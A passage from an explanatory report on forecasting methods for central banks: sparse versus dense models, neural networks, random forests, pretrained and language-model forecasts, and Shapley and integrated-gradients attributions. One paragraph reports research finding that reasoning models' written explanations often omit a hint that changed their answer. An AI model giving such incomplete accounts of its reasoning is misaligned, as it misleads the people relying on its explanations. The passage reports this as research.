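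In an experiment with six predictors in two groups of near-duplicates, elastic net's coefficients were much closer than lasso's to the true values, but lasso made better predictions. Choosing between them by forecast accuracy would therefore have selected the model that was less useful for interpretation.

A natural response is stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random subsamples and counts how often it selects each variable. This can mislead when predictors are highly correlated. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) reports a theorem by Faletto and Bien about two highly correlated predictors that matter equally and a third that matters less. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each of the two important predictors in about half of the subsamples and the less important one in nearly all of them. An official who ranked the variables by how often they were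 selected would therefore put the least important of the three first.

*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) makes selection more consistent by penalising each variable according to a ranking of its predictive power that allows for correlation with the others. This should help a forecaster who wants the same list of variables every quarter. But the ranking comes from the same data used to fit the model, so if a survey happens to predict better than wage costs in that sample, the method will probably select the survey more consistently, even though it is the wrong variable.

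### Is the economy sparse or dense?

Looking for a short list of indicators is at least reasonable if only a few matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested whether only a few do in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*. They needed a model that did not assume the answer, because lasso returns a short list and ridge a long one regardless of how many indicators matter.

The model uses a spike-and-slab prior. Each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q (the spike), and otherwise comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance σ²γ² (the slab), where σ² is the variance of the forecast errors. The model estimates from the data q, the probability that a predictor belongs in the model, and γ, which controls how large the included coefficients tend to be. The prior treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and does the same for the share of the outcome's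 variance that the predictors explain.

The model can therefore avoid overfitting by using few predictors or by keeping their coefficients small. Suppose 130 predictors together explain a quarter of the variance. The typical coefficient is about 0.23σ if 5% of them belong in the model, and about 0.05σ if all of them do.

Giannone and colleagues applied the model to six well-known data sets.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Predictors in the best-fitting models |
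|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 23%, but no clear set |
| Long-run growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | Nearly all |
| US stock market return over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | Unclear, leaning towards all |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate share, but no clear set |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
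| US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | Nearly all |

The results were clearly sparse only for the murder data. The square of income was in the model 65% of the time, and almost every other variable was rarely included.

Industrial production is the case closest to a central bank's work. The 130 predictors are the usual monthly series on output, jobs, orders, housing, prices, credit and financial markets, from February 1960 to December 2014. The best-fitting models include about 30 of them (23%), but the selection varies, and none of the 130 is systematically excluded. The data are fairly informative about how many predictors to use and much less so about which ones.

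Giannone and colleagues then checked the forecasts. For industrial production, they estimated the model on data up to 1969, predicted 1970, added a year, and repeated this 45 times. Averaging over all possible models gave better predictions than averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors. Choosing the single best small model usually did worse still. The same ranking held in the other data sets, except the one on murder rates. Relying on one short list of predictors will usually reduce accuracy, and Giannone and colleagues call the apparent clarity of such lists an "illusion of sparsity".

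They acknowledged a weakness: if a few important predictors are very highly correlated with a large group of irrelevant ones, the irrelevant ones can together imitate the important ones, and the model may look dense when the true model is sparse. This is the problem of wage costs and the survey on a larger scale. They replied that the dense and sparse models are then almost the same, which is a good answer for a forecaster but less useful to an official who wants to know which variable to act on.

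### Objections and newer evidence

Fava and Lopes objected that the prior pushes the results towards dense models. A model that gives a useless predictor a tiny coefficient fits the data almost exactly as well as one that leaves it out, so the model keeps including variables that do nothing. To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to five of the six data sets. In the murder data, the model included them 2% and 4% of the time. For growth across countries it included both more than half the time, and for stock market returns it included one of them 71% of the time. For industrial production the rates were 12% and 21%, not far below the 23% share of predictors in the best-fitting models.

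They also replaced the bell curve with a fatter-tailed distribution, so that an included coefficient is less likely to be tiny. With the fattest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production appeared in the model more than half the time, which an economist might well call sparse.

A simulation with 68 observations and 16 predictors unrelated to one another, of which three mattered, suggests that noise causes much of the difficulty in identifying the right predictors. When the three explained about 78% of the variance, the model identified them almost perfectly. When they explained about 9%, which is closer to what economists usually face, the model selected an irrelevant predictor almost as often as two of the relevant ones.

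The objection seriously weakens the 23% figure. It does less to undermine the claim that small models forecast worse, because that claim depends on predictions of new data, which Fava and Lopes did not compare in any of their experiments. They say they do not contradict the original conclusion that nobody should simply assume sparsity.

Gruber and Kastner found that whether dense or sparse priors forecast better depends on the period. They compared dense priors such as Minnesota with several sparse ones, using forecasts one quarter ahead from 1980 to early 2020. Dense priors were competitive until the financial crisis of 2007–08, and sparse ones were clearly better afterwards. The best prior overall was a sparse one that shrinks the coefficients on a variable's own past separately from those on the past of other variables, and the coefficients on other variables were sparser. An average that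 gave more weight to models that had recently done well was almost never worse than any single model. For some years after 2010, nearly all the weight went to one sparse model. An institution that used this average would have had good forecasts throughout, but its explanation of them would have changed completely within a few years.

Recent work has not settled the debate. Chi and colleagues, who include Giannone, forecast US unemployment from 130 predictors and again found shrinkage essential. They used a ridge-type penalty because they saw neither strong theoretical reasons nor evidence for sparse forecasting models, but they did not test this assumption. The other new evidence comes from finance. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) looks for the risks that explain why some assets earn more than others. It finds strong support for a dense model and worse results when the prior favours sparsity.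 *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds the opposite, using candidate sets so large that estimating the dense model required graphics processors. At that size, both types of model fit the past perfectly, and the sparse one can earn higher returns on new data. Central banks typically work with a few hundred indicators, so this result may not apply to them.

### The form of the variables

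Whether a model is sparse also depends on how the economist writes down the variables. Suppose output growth depends on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The model needs one coefficient if the data set contains the gap, but two of opposite sign if it contains the two rates instead. Ordinary least squares gives the same forecasts either way, but a lasso doesn't, because its penalty applies to different coefficients.

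*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) measures how much such choices matter in studies of cause and effect. Researchers estimating a policy's effect often have hundreds of possible control variables, and some use double selection, in which lassos choose the controls. The paper repeats three published analyses after recoding the controls in ways that don't change the ordinary least squares estimate, such as choosing a different state or year as the point of comparison. In a study of how wartime deaths of white soldiers opened better jobs to Black workers in the American South, the double-selection estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, with a standard error of about 0.15. The ordinary least squares estimate was 0.12.

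One of the three analyses used the American crime data, which had looked sparse to Giannone and colleagues. The estimated effect of legal abortion on murder ranged from −0.34 to +0.13, depending on what value the researchers subtracted from the controls before taking squares and higher powers. The square of income, for example, is a different variable for each value subtracted from income. Even a short and fairly clear list of selected variables may therefore depend on how the researchers coded the data.

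Kolesár and colleagues also devised two tests of the assumption that a few controls are enough, and at least one rejected it for six of the seven outcomes they examined. They advise using ordinary least squares unless the number of controls is close to the number of observations, because selection otherwise gains little. With one control for every five observations, selection can typically reduce the standard error by only about 11%.

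These results concern estimates of effects. Recoding the data should change a forecast less than it changes a single coefficient, but the list of selected variables is as sensitive to recoding as the coefficients are. An economist who reports that a lasso selected the long-term interest rate should also report which other forms of the variable she included as candidates.

### What a short list tells a policymaker

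When a lasso keeps only seven of 130 indicators, a committee can see the forecast's full calculation. Staff can multiply the seven readings by their coefficients and see which reading changed the forecast since last month. They know which data releases to check before the next meeting, and if a statistics office revises one of the seven series, they can work out at once how the forecast changes. A ridge model generally keeps all 130 indicators, so staff have no such short list, although they can rewrite its forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes.

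The other 123 indicators are not necessarily unimportant. Some are probably close substitutes for the seven and could replace one that an agency stops publishing. Others may be missing because policy has been working. In the made-up economy, for example, price pressure would be missing if the bank fully offset it. A lasso with no measure of price pressure could also drop the interest rate, because the rate has no correlation with inflation if the bank raises it by about 1.87 points for each point of price pressure.

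The list also does not show what has changed in the economy. If the March model contains wage costs and the June model contains the managers' survey, sentiment has not necessarily replaced wages as the source of inflation, because nearly one sample in four would produce the survey even if the economy had not changed. The length of the list also depends partly on modelling conventions. In one exercise in *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026), with 200 macroeconomic candidates, a lasso tuned for the smallest validation error kept between one and five of them on average. A common, more cautious tuning rule kept none, and a variant of the lasso kept as many as 30.

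Selecting groups of indicators may make the selection more stable. Mogliani and Simoni (2024), in *Bayesian Bi-level Sparse Group Regressions for Macroeconomic Density Forecasting*, sort indicators into blocks such as production, employment and housing. Their prior selects blocks, then variables within them. They tested the method on current-quarter US economic growth and argue that it gives policymakers forecasts they can interpret. Close substitutes usually belong to the same block, so the choice of block should change less often than the choice of variable, and a committee often needs no more detail than "the labour market". But the economist must define the blocks before estimation. If she puts wage costs under the labour market and the managers' survey under business sentiment, the model again selects between two indicators that move together.

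## What neural networks and tree ensembles gain in accuracy and lose in transparency

A ridge or lasso model gives each indicator a single coefficient, even if that coefficient is a poor guide to policy. In a neural network or a random forest, the effect of one indicator depends on the values of the others. These models can therefore capture relations that a linear model misses, such as energy costs feeding into other prices only when demand is strong. But they are much harder to interpret, and for most economic series they are only modestly more accurate than a simple model.

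### Inside a small neural network

A network with one hidden layer turns indicators into a forecast in two steps. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the indicators, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple curve. One common curve, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the hidden units plus another constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps from a random starting point.

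Suppose a network has two indicators, wage growth w and energy prices e, both in standard deviations from their averages, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, w + e − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5w − e)

Inflation forecast = 2 + 0.6h₁ − 0.2h₂

If w is 1 and e is 2, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the forecast is 3.2%. Raising w to 2 adds 0.6 percentage points. The same rise in wage growth adds 0.5 points if energy prices are at their average, and lowers the forecast by 0.1 points if they are one standard deviation below it. Even in this tiny network, the effect of wage growth on the forecast depends on energy prices.

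Real networks are much larger. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) used 122 monthly US series covering 672 months, from 1960 to 2015. A network with one reading of each series as input and 64 hidden units would need 122 × 64 = 7,808 weights and 64 constants for the hidden layer, plus 64 weights and one constant for the output, for a total of 7,937 parameters, or about 12 for every month of data.

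Each combination of active and inactive units gives the network a different linear equation, and 64 units allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. An economist could write down the equation behind this month's forecast, but next month's forecast may use a different one.

The individual weights have no fixed meaning either. Swapping the two hidden units in the example, along with their weights, leaves every forecast unchanged, and 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Doubling all the numbers inside h₁ and halving its output weight from 0.6 to 0.3 also leaves the forecasts unchanged. Staff who retrain a network after a new quarter of data therefore cannot tell what changed by comparing the old and new weights.

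### Inside a random forest

A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort past months into groups, called leaves. Its forecast is the average inflation that followed the past months in the same leaf as the current month. For each question, the algorithm chooses the indicator and threshold that most reduce the squared errors. A tree with a few questions is easy to read, but a small change in the data can alter an early question and everything below it.

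A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to its own random resample of the past. Medeiros and colleagues used 500 trees and 508 candidate predictors, mostly lagged values of their 122 series. At each split, the algorithm considered only a random third of the candidates, and kept splitting until about five months remained in each leaf. With nearly 500 months of data, that gives roughly 100 leaves per tree and 50,000 in the forest.

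The random third makes the trees less alike, which is important for accuracy. If the noise in each tree's forecast has variance v and the noise in any two trees has correlation ρ, the average of M trees has a noise variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If each tree's forecast has variance v and the correlation between trees is 0.5, the average of 500 trees has a variance of about 0.50v, and adding thousands more trees would barely reduce it. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces the variance to about 0.30v. But the less alike the trees are, the less an economist can learn about the forest from any one of them. They can follow the current month's data through a single tree, but the forecast averages 500 such paths, which pass through different splits.

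An ordinary forest also cannot forecast inflation higher than any in its training data, because every leaf is an average of past values. Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, give the trees unequal weights, some negative, to improve accuracy. The forecast is then no longer a plain average of the trees, and a negatively weighted tree that predicts higher inflation lowers the overall forecast.

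### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Like lassos that select different variables, two networks can predict equally well and still differ in what they imply about the economy. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, who devised random forests, trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, using different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions. They gave different pictures of the data but had about the same error on new cases.

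Demand was strong during the euro area's energy shock of 2022 but not during that of 2026, so a central bank needs to know whether a network attributes inflation to energy prices or to demand. Suppose, for simplicity, that energy prices and demand were both three standard deviations above normal in 2022 and inflation was six percentage points above normal. A network that adds two points of inflation for each standard deviation of energy prices fits that episode as well as one that adds two points for each standard deviation of demand. If energy prices are later two standard deviations above normal and demand is normal, the first network forecasts inflation four points above normal and the second forecasts normal inflation.

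Different types of model also disagree about the drivers. Medeiros and colleagues compared the most important predictors in a ridge regression and a random forest, both among the dense models that forecast best in their tests. The ridge regression relied most on past inflation, prices and employment, while the forest relied most on detailed price series, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing. Both rankings were stable across forecast horizons, so a user who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

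Forecasters make networks more reliable in several ways. Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, so that the forecast does not depend too heavily on any one unit. Early stopping ends training before the network starts to fit noise, usually when its errors on data held back from training stop falling. A third method trains several networks from different starting weights and averages their forecasts. If the noise in ten networks' forecasts has a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the noise variance by 45%.

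None of these methods makes a network interpretable. Dropout tends to spread information over many units, so each unit is even harder to interpret by itself. Ten networks of the size described above have 79,370 parameters in total. Averaging the forecasts of the energy network and the demand network gives a figure two points above normal, which follows from neither network's explanation and hides their disagreement.

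Chi and colleagues found that their results changed little when they trained their networks from different random starting points. Their networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of eight units, and strongly penalised. Stable accuracy gives more reason to trust the forecasts, but Breiman's experiment shows that similarly accurate models can lead to different explanations.

### How much accuracy improves

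Economists long doubted that large models could forecast inflation better than simple models based only on past inflation. James Stock and Mark Watson wrote in 2010 that it was "exceedingly difficult" to improve systematically on these simple models.

Medeiros and colleagues challenged this view by forecasting US consumer price inflation for every month from 1990 to 2015, up to a year ahead. They re-estimated each model on a moving window of earlier data. The random forest did best overall, ahead of autoregressions, factor models, penalised regressions, a Bayesian VAR, boosted trees and deep networks. Machine learning cut mean squared error by up to about 30%, or 16% in root mean squared error, a measure of typical forecast error. It also forecast more accurately in a test on 2001–15 that used only the data available at the time.

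In one textbook model, households would give up 0.16% of their consumption to avoid a 20% increase in the mean squared error of inflation forecasts. By comparison, Lucas estimated the cost of all business cycles at 0.10% of consumption. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a central bank should not dismiss a real improvement in accuracy merely because the model is opaque.

Medeiros and colleagues also tested whether the forest was more accurate because it selected better variables or because it allowed nonlinear relations. They fitted linear regressions to the variables the forest selected, and a forest to variables selected by a lasso-type method. These hybrids beat the full forest only at the one-month horizon. The full forest was better at longer horizons, so both variable selection and nonlinearity seem to matter. The full forest's advantage was greatest in recessions and periods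 of high uncertainty, especially during and after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) compared models to find which features of machine learning improve forecasts. The models differed in whether they allowed nonlinear relations, how they restrained large sets of predictors, how their settings were chosen and which errors they penalised. The paper found that nonlinearity was the "true game changer", and that its benefits coincided with uncertainty, financial stress and the bursting of housing bubbles. The standard factor model was still the best way to handle many predictors. Medeiros and colleagues had found factor models inadequate, perhaps because they studied only inflation, whereas Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also forecast output, unemployment, housing starts and an interest-rate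 gap.

Newer studies report smaller gains from nonlinearity. Chi and colleagues chose their network's design by its forecasts for 1980–99, then tested it on data from 2000 onwards. They mainly forecast the change in US unemployment one month ahead, and found that nonlinearity improved accuracy only a little once the model had enough shrinkage. They left out data revisions and staggered publication dates, so the test is somewhat easier than real forecasting. But because it was designed to separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of shrinkage, it is good evidence that a penalised linear model can provide much of a network's benefit.

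Which model is most accurate also depends on the forecast horizon. In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, Agyekum (2026) forecast Canadian inflation with monthly data from January 2012 to April 2026, using only past inflation, past unemployment and the calendar month. One month ahead, an ARIMA, a traditional model based on inflation's own past, was significantly more accurate than every machine-learning model. At six and twelve months, random forests and boosted trees had errors 30–75% smaller than those of the ARIMA and a vector autoregression (VAR). Recurrent networks, which process the months in sequence, were competitive only at the shortest horizon.

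Gains of up to 75% are far larger than those in the US studies. They come from 172 months that include a single surge in inflation and its reversal, so they probably reflect that episode more than a general advantage of forests. Agyekum attributes the recurrent networks' poor results to overfitting, even though the networks had only 32 units and used dropout and early stopping. The early stopping relied on training error, which is a weak safeguard because an overfitting network keeps reducing that error.

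Blaha (2026), of the Czech National Bank, also reports gains over linear benchmarks for Czech inflation. He uses a quantile regression forest, a method that predicts a range of outcomes. The ECB also uses it for euro-area inflation. Attolico (2025) reviews forecasts of current-quarter growth in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*. He concludes that no class of model is always best, and that flexible models can lose much of their advantage when samples are short and data are noisy. He writes that ensembles and networks come with an "explainability debt", because users need extra tools to recover the reasons for a forecast. Some economists who build economic restrictions into networks argue that these restrictions need not reduce accuracy.

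### Pretrained time-series models

A newer approach is to train one large network on many time series from many fields and then apply it to a new series without re-estimating it. Chronos-2, one of the strongest such models, has 120 million parameters. These models make forecasting easier for an institution with little data, but they risk data leakage, because the training data may include the outcomes used to test the forecasts. The data may also contain revised figures that no forecaster had at the time, and the average revision to US economic growth exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate.

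Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a model that avoids both kinds of leakage. They first trained a network with one million parameters on about ten million artificial series. For each forecast date, they then trained it further on series simulated or resampled from the data published by then, using VARs, factor models and autoregressions. They tested it on 123 US monthly series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020.

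The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of an AR(1), an autoregression that uses only the previous month's value. A value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the AR(1).

| Outcome and horizon | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 123 series, 1 month | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| Median of 123 series, 12 months | 1.029 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
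| Payroll employment, 1 month | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Payroll employment, 12 months | 1.042 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Unemployment rate, 1 month | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Unemployment rate, 12 months | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.962 | 0.967 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.040 | 1.023 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 1.557 | 1.576 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
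| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 1.126 | 1.038 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, but usually only slightly. For the median series, its errors were 3% smaller one month ahead and 0.5% smaller a year ahead. An institution that used it for a typical series would replace a two-coefficient model with one that has a million parameters and gain little accuracy.

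Payroll employment is the main exception, with errors 25% smaller one month ahead and 10% smaller a year ahead. For unemployment one month ahead, the Bayesian VAR did as well as Chronos-2, so choosing the larger, more opaque model would not have improved accuracy. The VAR's very poor forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate depend partly on how the exercise transformed the data, and Carriero and colleagues warn against reading them as contradicting earlier, more favourable results.

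The gains were also uneven over time. MACROCAST did best around the 2001 recession and the crisis of 2008–09. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm expansions of the mid-2000s and 2016–19, and it forecast the Fed's interest rate better than MACROCAST in 2022–23, when the rate rose steadily. A central bank would therefore benefit most from a flexible model in a crisis, which is also when its policymakers most need to know why the forecast has moved.

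### Forecasts by language models

A large language model can produce a forecast and a written explanation from a short request. In 2024, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici used Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation. According to Carriero and colleagues, PaLM's errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. But Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, point out that PaLM's training data covered the 2019–23 test period, so the result may not carry over to new forecasts.

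In early 2025, the Czech National Bank tested language models for forecasting Czech inflation. The models sometimes matched or beat analysts, but methodological problems made the results unreliable, according to Lead Stories' *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI* (2025). The bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* says an advantage of such models is that they do not depend on any particular economic theory. The disadvantage is that no equations show which view of the economy produced a forecast.

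In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether language models can ignore what happened after a given date. In one example, they asked the model Kimi-K2 to imagine it was May 2005 and forecast the Fed's interest rate a year later. They gave it the current rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. The model forecast 5.0%, the actual rate in May 2006.

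The model's explanation was reasonable. Inflation was above the level Fed officials were comfortable with, and the Fed usually moved in quarter-point steps, so increases at eight meetings would add two points. But the model's training data also included years of writing about what the Fed did in 2006, and the explanation doesn't show whether that writing influenced the answer.

The main test repeats the question with the same statistics and cutoff but moves the forecast date to after the model's release. If a model used only the permitted information, repeated runs should give the same spread of forecasts for both dates. Every model tested failed. A second version checks for a different bias, which would arise because a model has far more background knowledge about past years than it will have about the future. All the models failed this version too. Past accuracy may therefore overstate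 how well a language model will forecast, even if the model doesn't simply repeat the outcome.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared modern language models with ChronoGPT, a family of small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. They gave each model only a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first estimate of US growth was above 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A version of ChronoGPT that had no access to the outcomes scored 0.48. Six of seven modern models scored significantly higher, which means they had stored some information about which years were strong.

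This does not show how much the stored information improves forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues had the models score Federal Reserve statements and minutes, then used the scores as inputs to forecasts of current-quarter growth and inflation. Scores from models whose training data might have included the outcomes improved the accuracy of growth forecasts by at most a few percent, but with only 50 quarters the test could not reliably detect a gain below about 9%. No improvement from the scores remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. These were open models with up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so stronger models might extract more from the same text.

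Better tests are difficult to run. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that hiding names from a model removes only some of the cues to what it has memorised, and that training clean models from scratch is expensive. Testing a model only on events after its training ends removes the problem but leaves little data. A model whose training ended in December 2025 has fewer than a dozen monthly inflation figures to forecast by December 2026.

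A model's written reasons can also be incomplete when it has not seen the outcome. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Both models are old and the questions were not about economics, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can omit the information that determined the answer.

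Economists can partly check such an explanation by changing the inputs it cites. If Kimi-K2's 5.0% forecast depended on high inflation, repeating the question with inflation at 2% instead of 3.5% should produce a clearly lower rate. If the forecast hardly changed, the explanation would be wrong. If it did change, inflation would matter to the forecast, but the rest of the explanation could still be untrue.

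## Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Staff who cannot interpret a model can still change one input, run the model again and see how far the forecast moves. Most tools for explaining black-box forecasts build on this experiment. These tools produce post-hoc explanations of a prediction, which staff compute after training the model and without changing it. Economists often use permutation importance or Shapley values. Integrated gradients is a quicker method for neural networks.

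### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one indicator. Staff shuffle that indicator's values among the months held back for testing, so that the oil price of January 2008 might end up in May 2015, then recompute the forecasts with everything else unchanged. The indicator's importance is the new average error divided by the old one, and a ratio of 1 means that shuffling did not change the average error. One shuffle can be unrepresentative, so staff repeat it several times and average the results.

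This gives a ranking for the whole test period but cannot explain this month's forecast. It also requires actual outcomes, which nobody has yet for a forecast of next year.

Permutation importance also understates the influence of indicators that duplicate each other. Suppose inflation moves one for one with labour costs, which have a variance of 1, and the data set contains the same labour-cost series twice. If a model puts all its weight on one copy, shuffling that copy raises the mean squared error by 2. A model that puts half its weight on each copy makes the same forecasts, but shuffling either copy raises its error by only 0.5. An official who looked at the second model's ranking could easily conclude that labour costs matter little.

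### Shapley values

A committee usually wants to know why the current forecast is high. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 4.0% in a year with an energy shock and a tight labour market, and staff rerun it with one or both drivers set to normal levels.

| Energy shock | Tight labour market | Predicted inflation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0% |
| Yes | No | 2.6% |
| No | Yes | 2.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 4.0% |

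The two drivers together add 2.0 percentage points. If staff add the energy shock first, it raises the forecast by 0.6 points, from 2.0% to 2.6%. If they add it after the tight labour market, it raises the forecast by 1.6 points, from 2.4% to 4.0%. Neither order is preferable, so they take the average, 1.1 points. The labour market adds 0.4 points if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.9, so the two contributions add up to the full 2.0 points.

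These averages are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's prediction when only the inputs in S have their actual values, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when j also has its actual value. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j in a random order. With three inputs, for example, j comes first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and second, after one particular other input, with probability 1/6.

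The decomposition starts from a reference value, v of the empty set, which is usually the model's average prediction. In the example it is 2.0%.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier explanation methods together under the name SHAP and explained why the Shapley formula is special. They considered all methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up. Shapley values are the only such numbers with these three properties:

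- Local accuracy: the contributions and the reference value add up to the model's prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall.

For a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its average. A committee that already has a short linear model therefore learns little from Shapley values.

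### Why an exact division can mislead

The table shows that the model's inflation forecast would fall from 4.0% to 2.6% if the labour market returned to normal, and by 1.6 points if the energy shock were removed instead. A committee member who reads that the tight labour market contributes 0.9 points might expect a normal labour market to lower the forecast only to 3.1%.

The two removals add up to 3.0 points, although the drivers together added only 2.0. On their own, energy adds 0.6 points and the labour market 0.4. The remaining point appears only when both are present, perhaps because firms find it easier to pass on energy costs when demand is strong. Removing either driver eliminates this whole point, so adding the two removals counts it twice. The Shapley values split it equally, which gives energy 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 points and the labour market 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

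The Shapley values are correct. The method must divide the shared point somehow for the contributions to add up to the total, so they no longer show how the forecast would change without one of the drivers. If a member wants to know how a normal labour market would change the forecast, staff should run the model once with that input changed and report 1.4.

Even 1.4 is only the model's response to a change in one input. A rate rise that cooled the labour market would also affect the exchange rate and spending, and the model's link between the labour market and inflation may be an association that policy cannot use. Some researchers have proposed causal Shapley values, which build an assumed causal structure into the calculation.

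### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient measures how much the forecast changes for a tiny change in each input. The gradient at the current data can be misleading where the network is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the function's value is due entirely to the input.

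Their solution was to move all inputs together in a straight line from a reference point x′ to their actual values x, and to average the gradient along the way:

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These contributions also add up to the difference between the forecast and the prediction at the reference point. The method typically takes 20 to 300 runs of the network, whereas the number of runs for exact Shapley values doubles with every extra input.

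The small network in the previous section shows how the two methods can differ. With wage growth one standard deviation above average and energy prices two above, it forecasts 3.2%, compared with 2.0% when both are average. The first hidden unit becomes active a third of the way along the straight line from the average inputs to these values. From there, each standard deviation of either indicator adds 0.6 percentage points to the forecast. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 1 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 points to wage growth and 2 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 to energy prices.

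The Shapley values are 0.25 for wage growth and 0.95 for energy prices. They also use the combination of high wage growth and average energy prices, which the straight line never passes through and where the network's second hidden unit lowers the forecast by 0.1 points. If staff set wage growth to its average and left energy prices high, the forecast would fall by 0.6 points. The contribution of wage growth could therefore be given as 0.25, 0.4 or 0.6 points, all calculated correctly from the same six-term network.

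The disagreement is starker in a case that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss. Suppose a forecast of output equals the quantity of the scarcer of two materials, with one unit of the first available and three of the second. Integrated gradients attributes all the output to the first material, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

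Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. They recommend that anyone who publishes an explanation also publish the choices behind it, such as the reference point.

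### Explaining forecasts of US unemployment

Buckmann and Joseph, two Bank of England economists, developed a procedure for using these tools in a policy institution in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (2022). They first compare models to see whether machine learning is worth the extra effort. They then measure which indicators matter and how, and finally test whether the indicators' contributions correspond to actual outcomes.

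They applied it to the change in the US unemployment rate over the following year, with monthly data from 1959 to 2019. They chose nine indicators by hand to represent different parts of the economy: industrial production, consumption, personal income, consumer prices, oil prices, the S&P 500 share index, business loans, the money supply and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. The tenth input was the past change in unemployment. They tested the models on 359 months starting in January 1990, training only on earlier months and retraining the larger models once a year.

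The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. Support vector regression is a machine-learning method that predicts from a month's similarity to selected past months.

| Model | 1990–2019 | September 2008–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.718 |
| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.762 |
| Autoregression with one lag | 0.608 | 0.811 |
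| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.886 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.648 | 0.872 |

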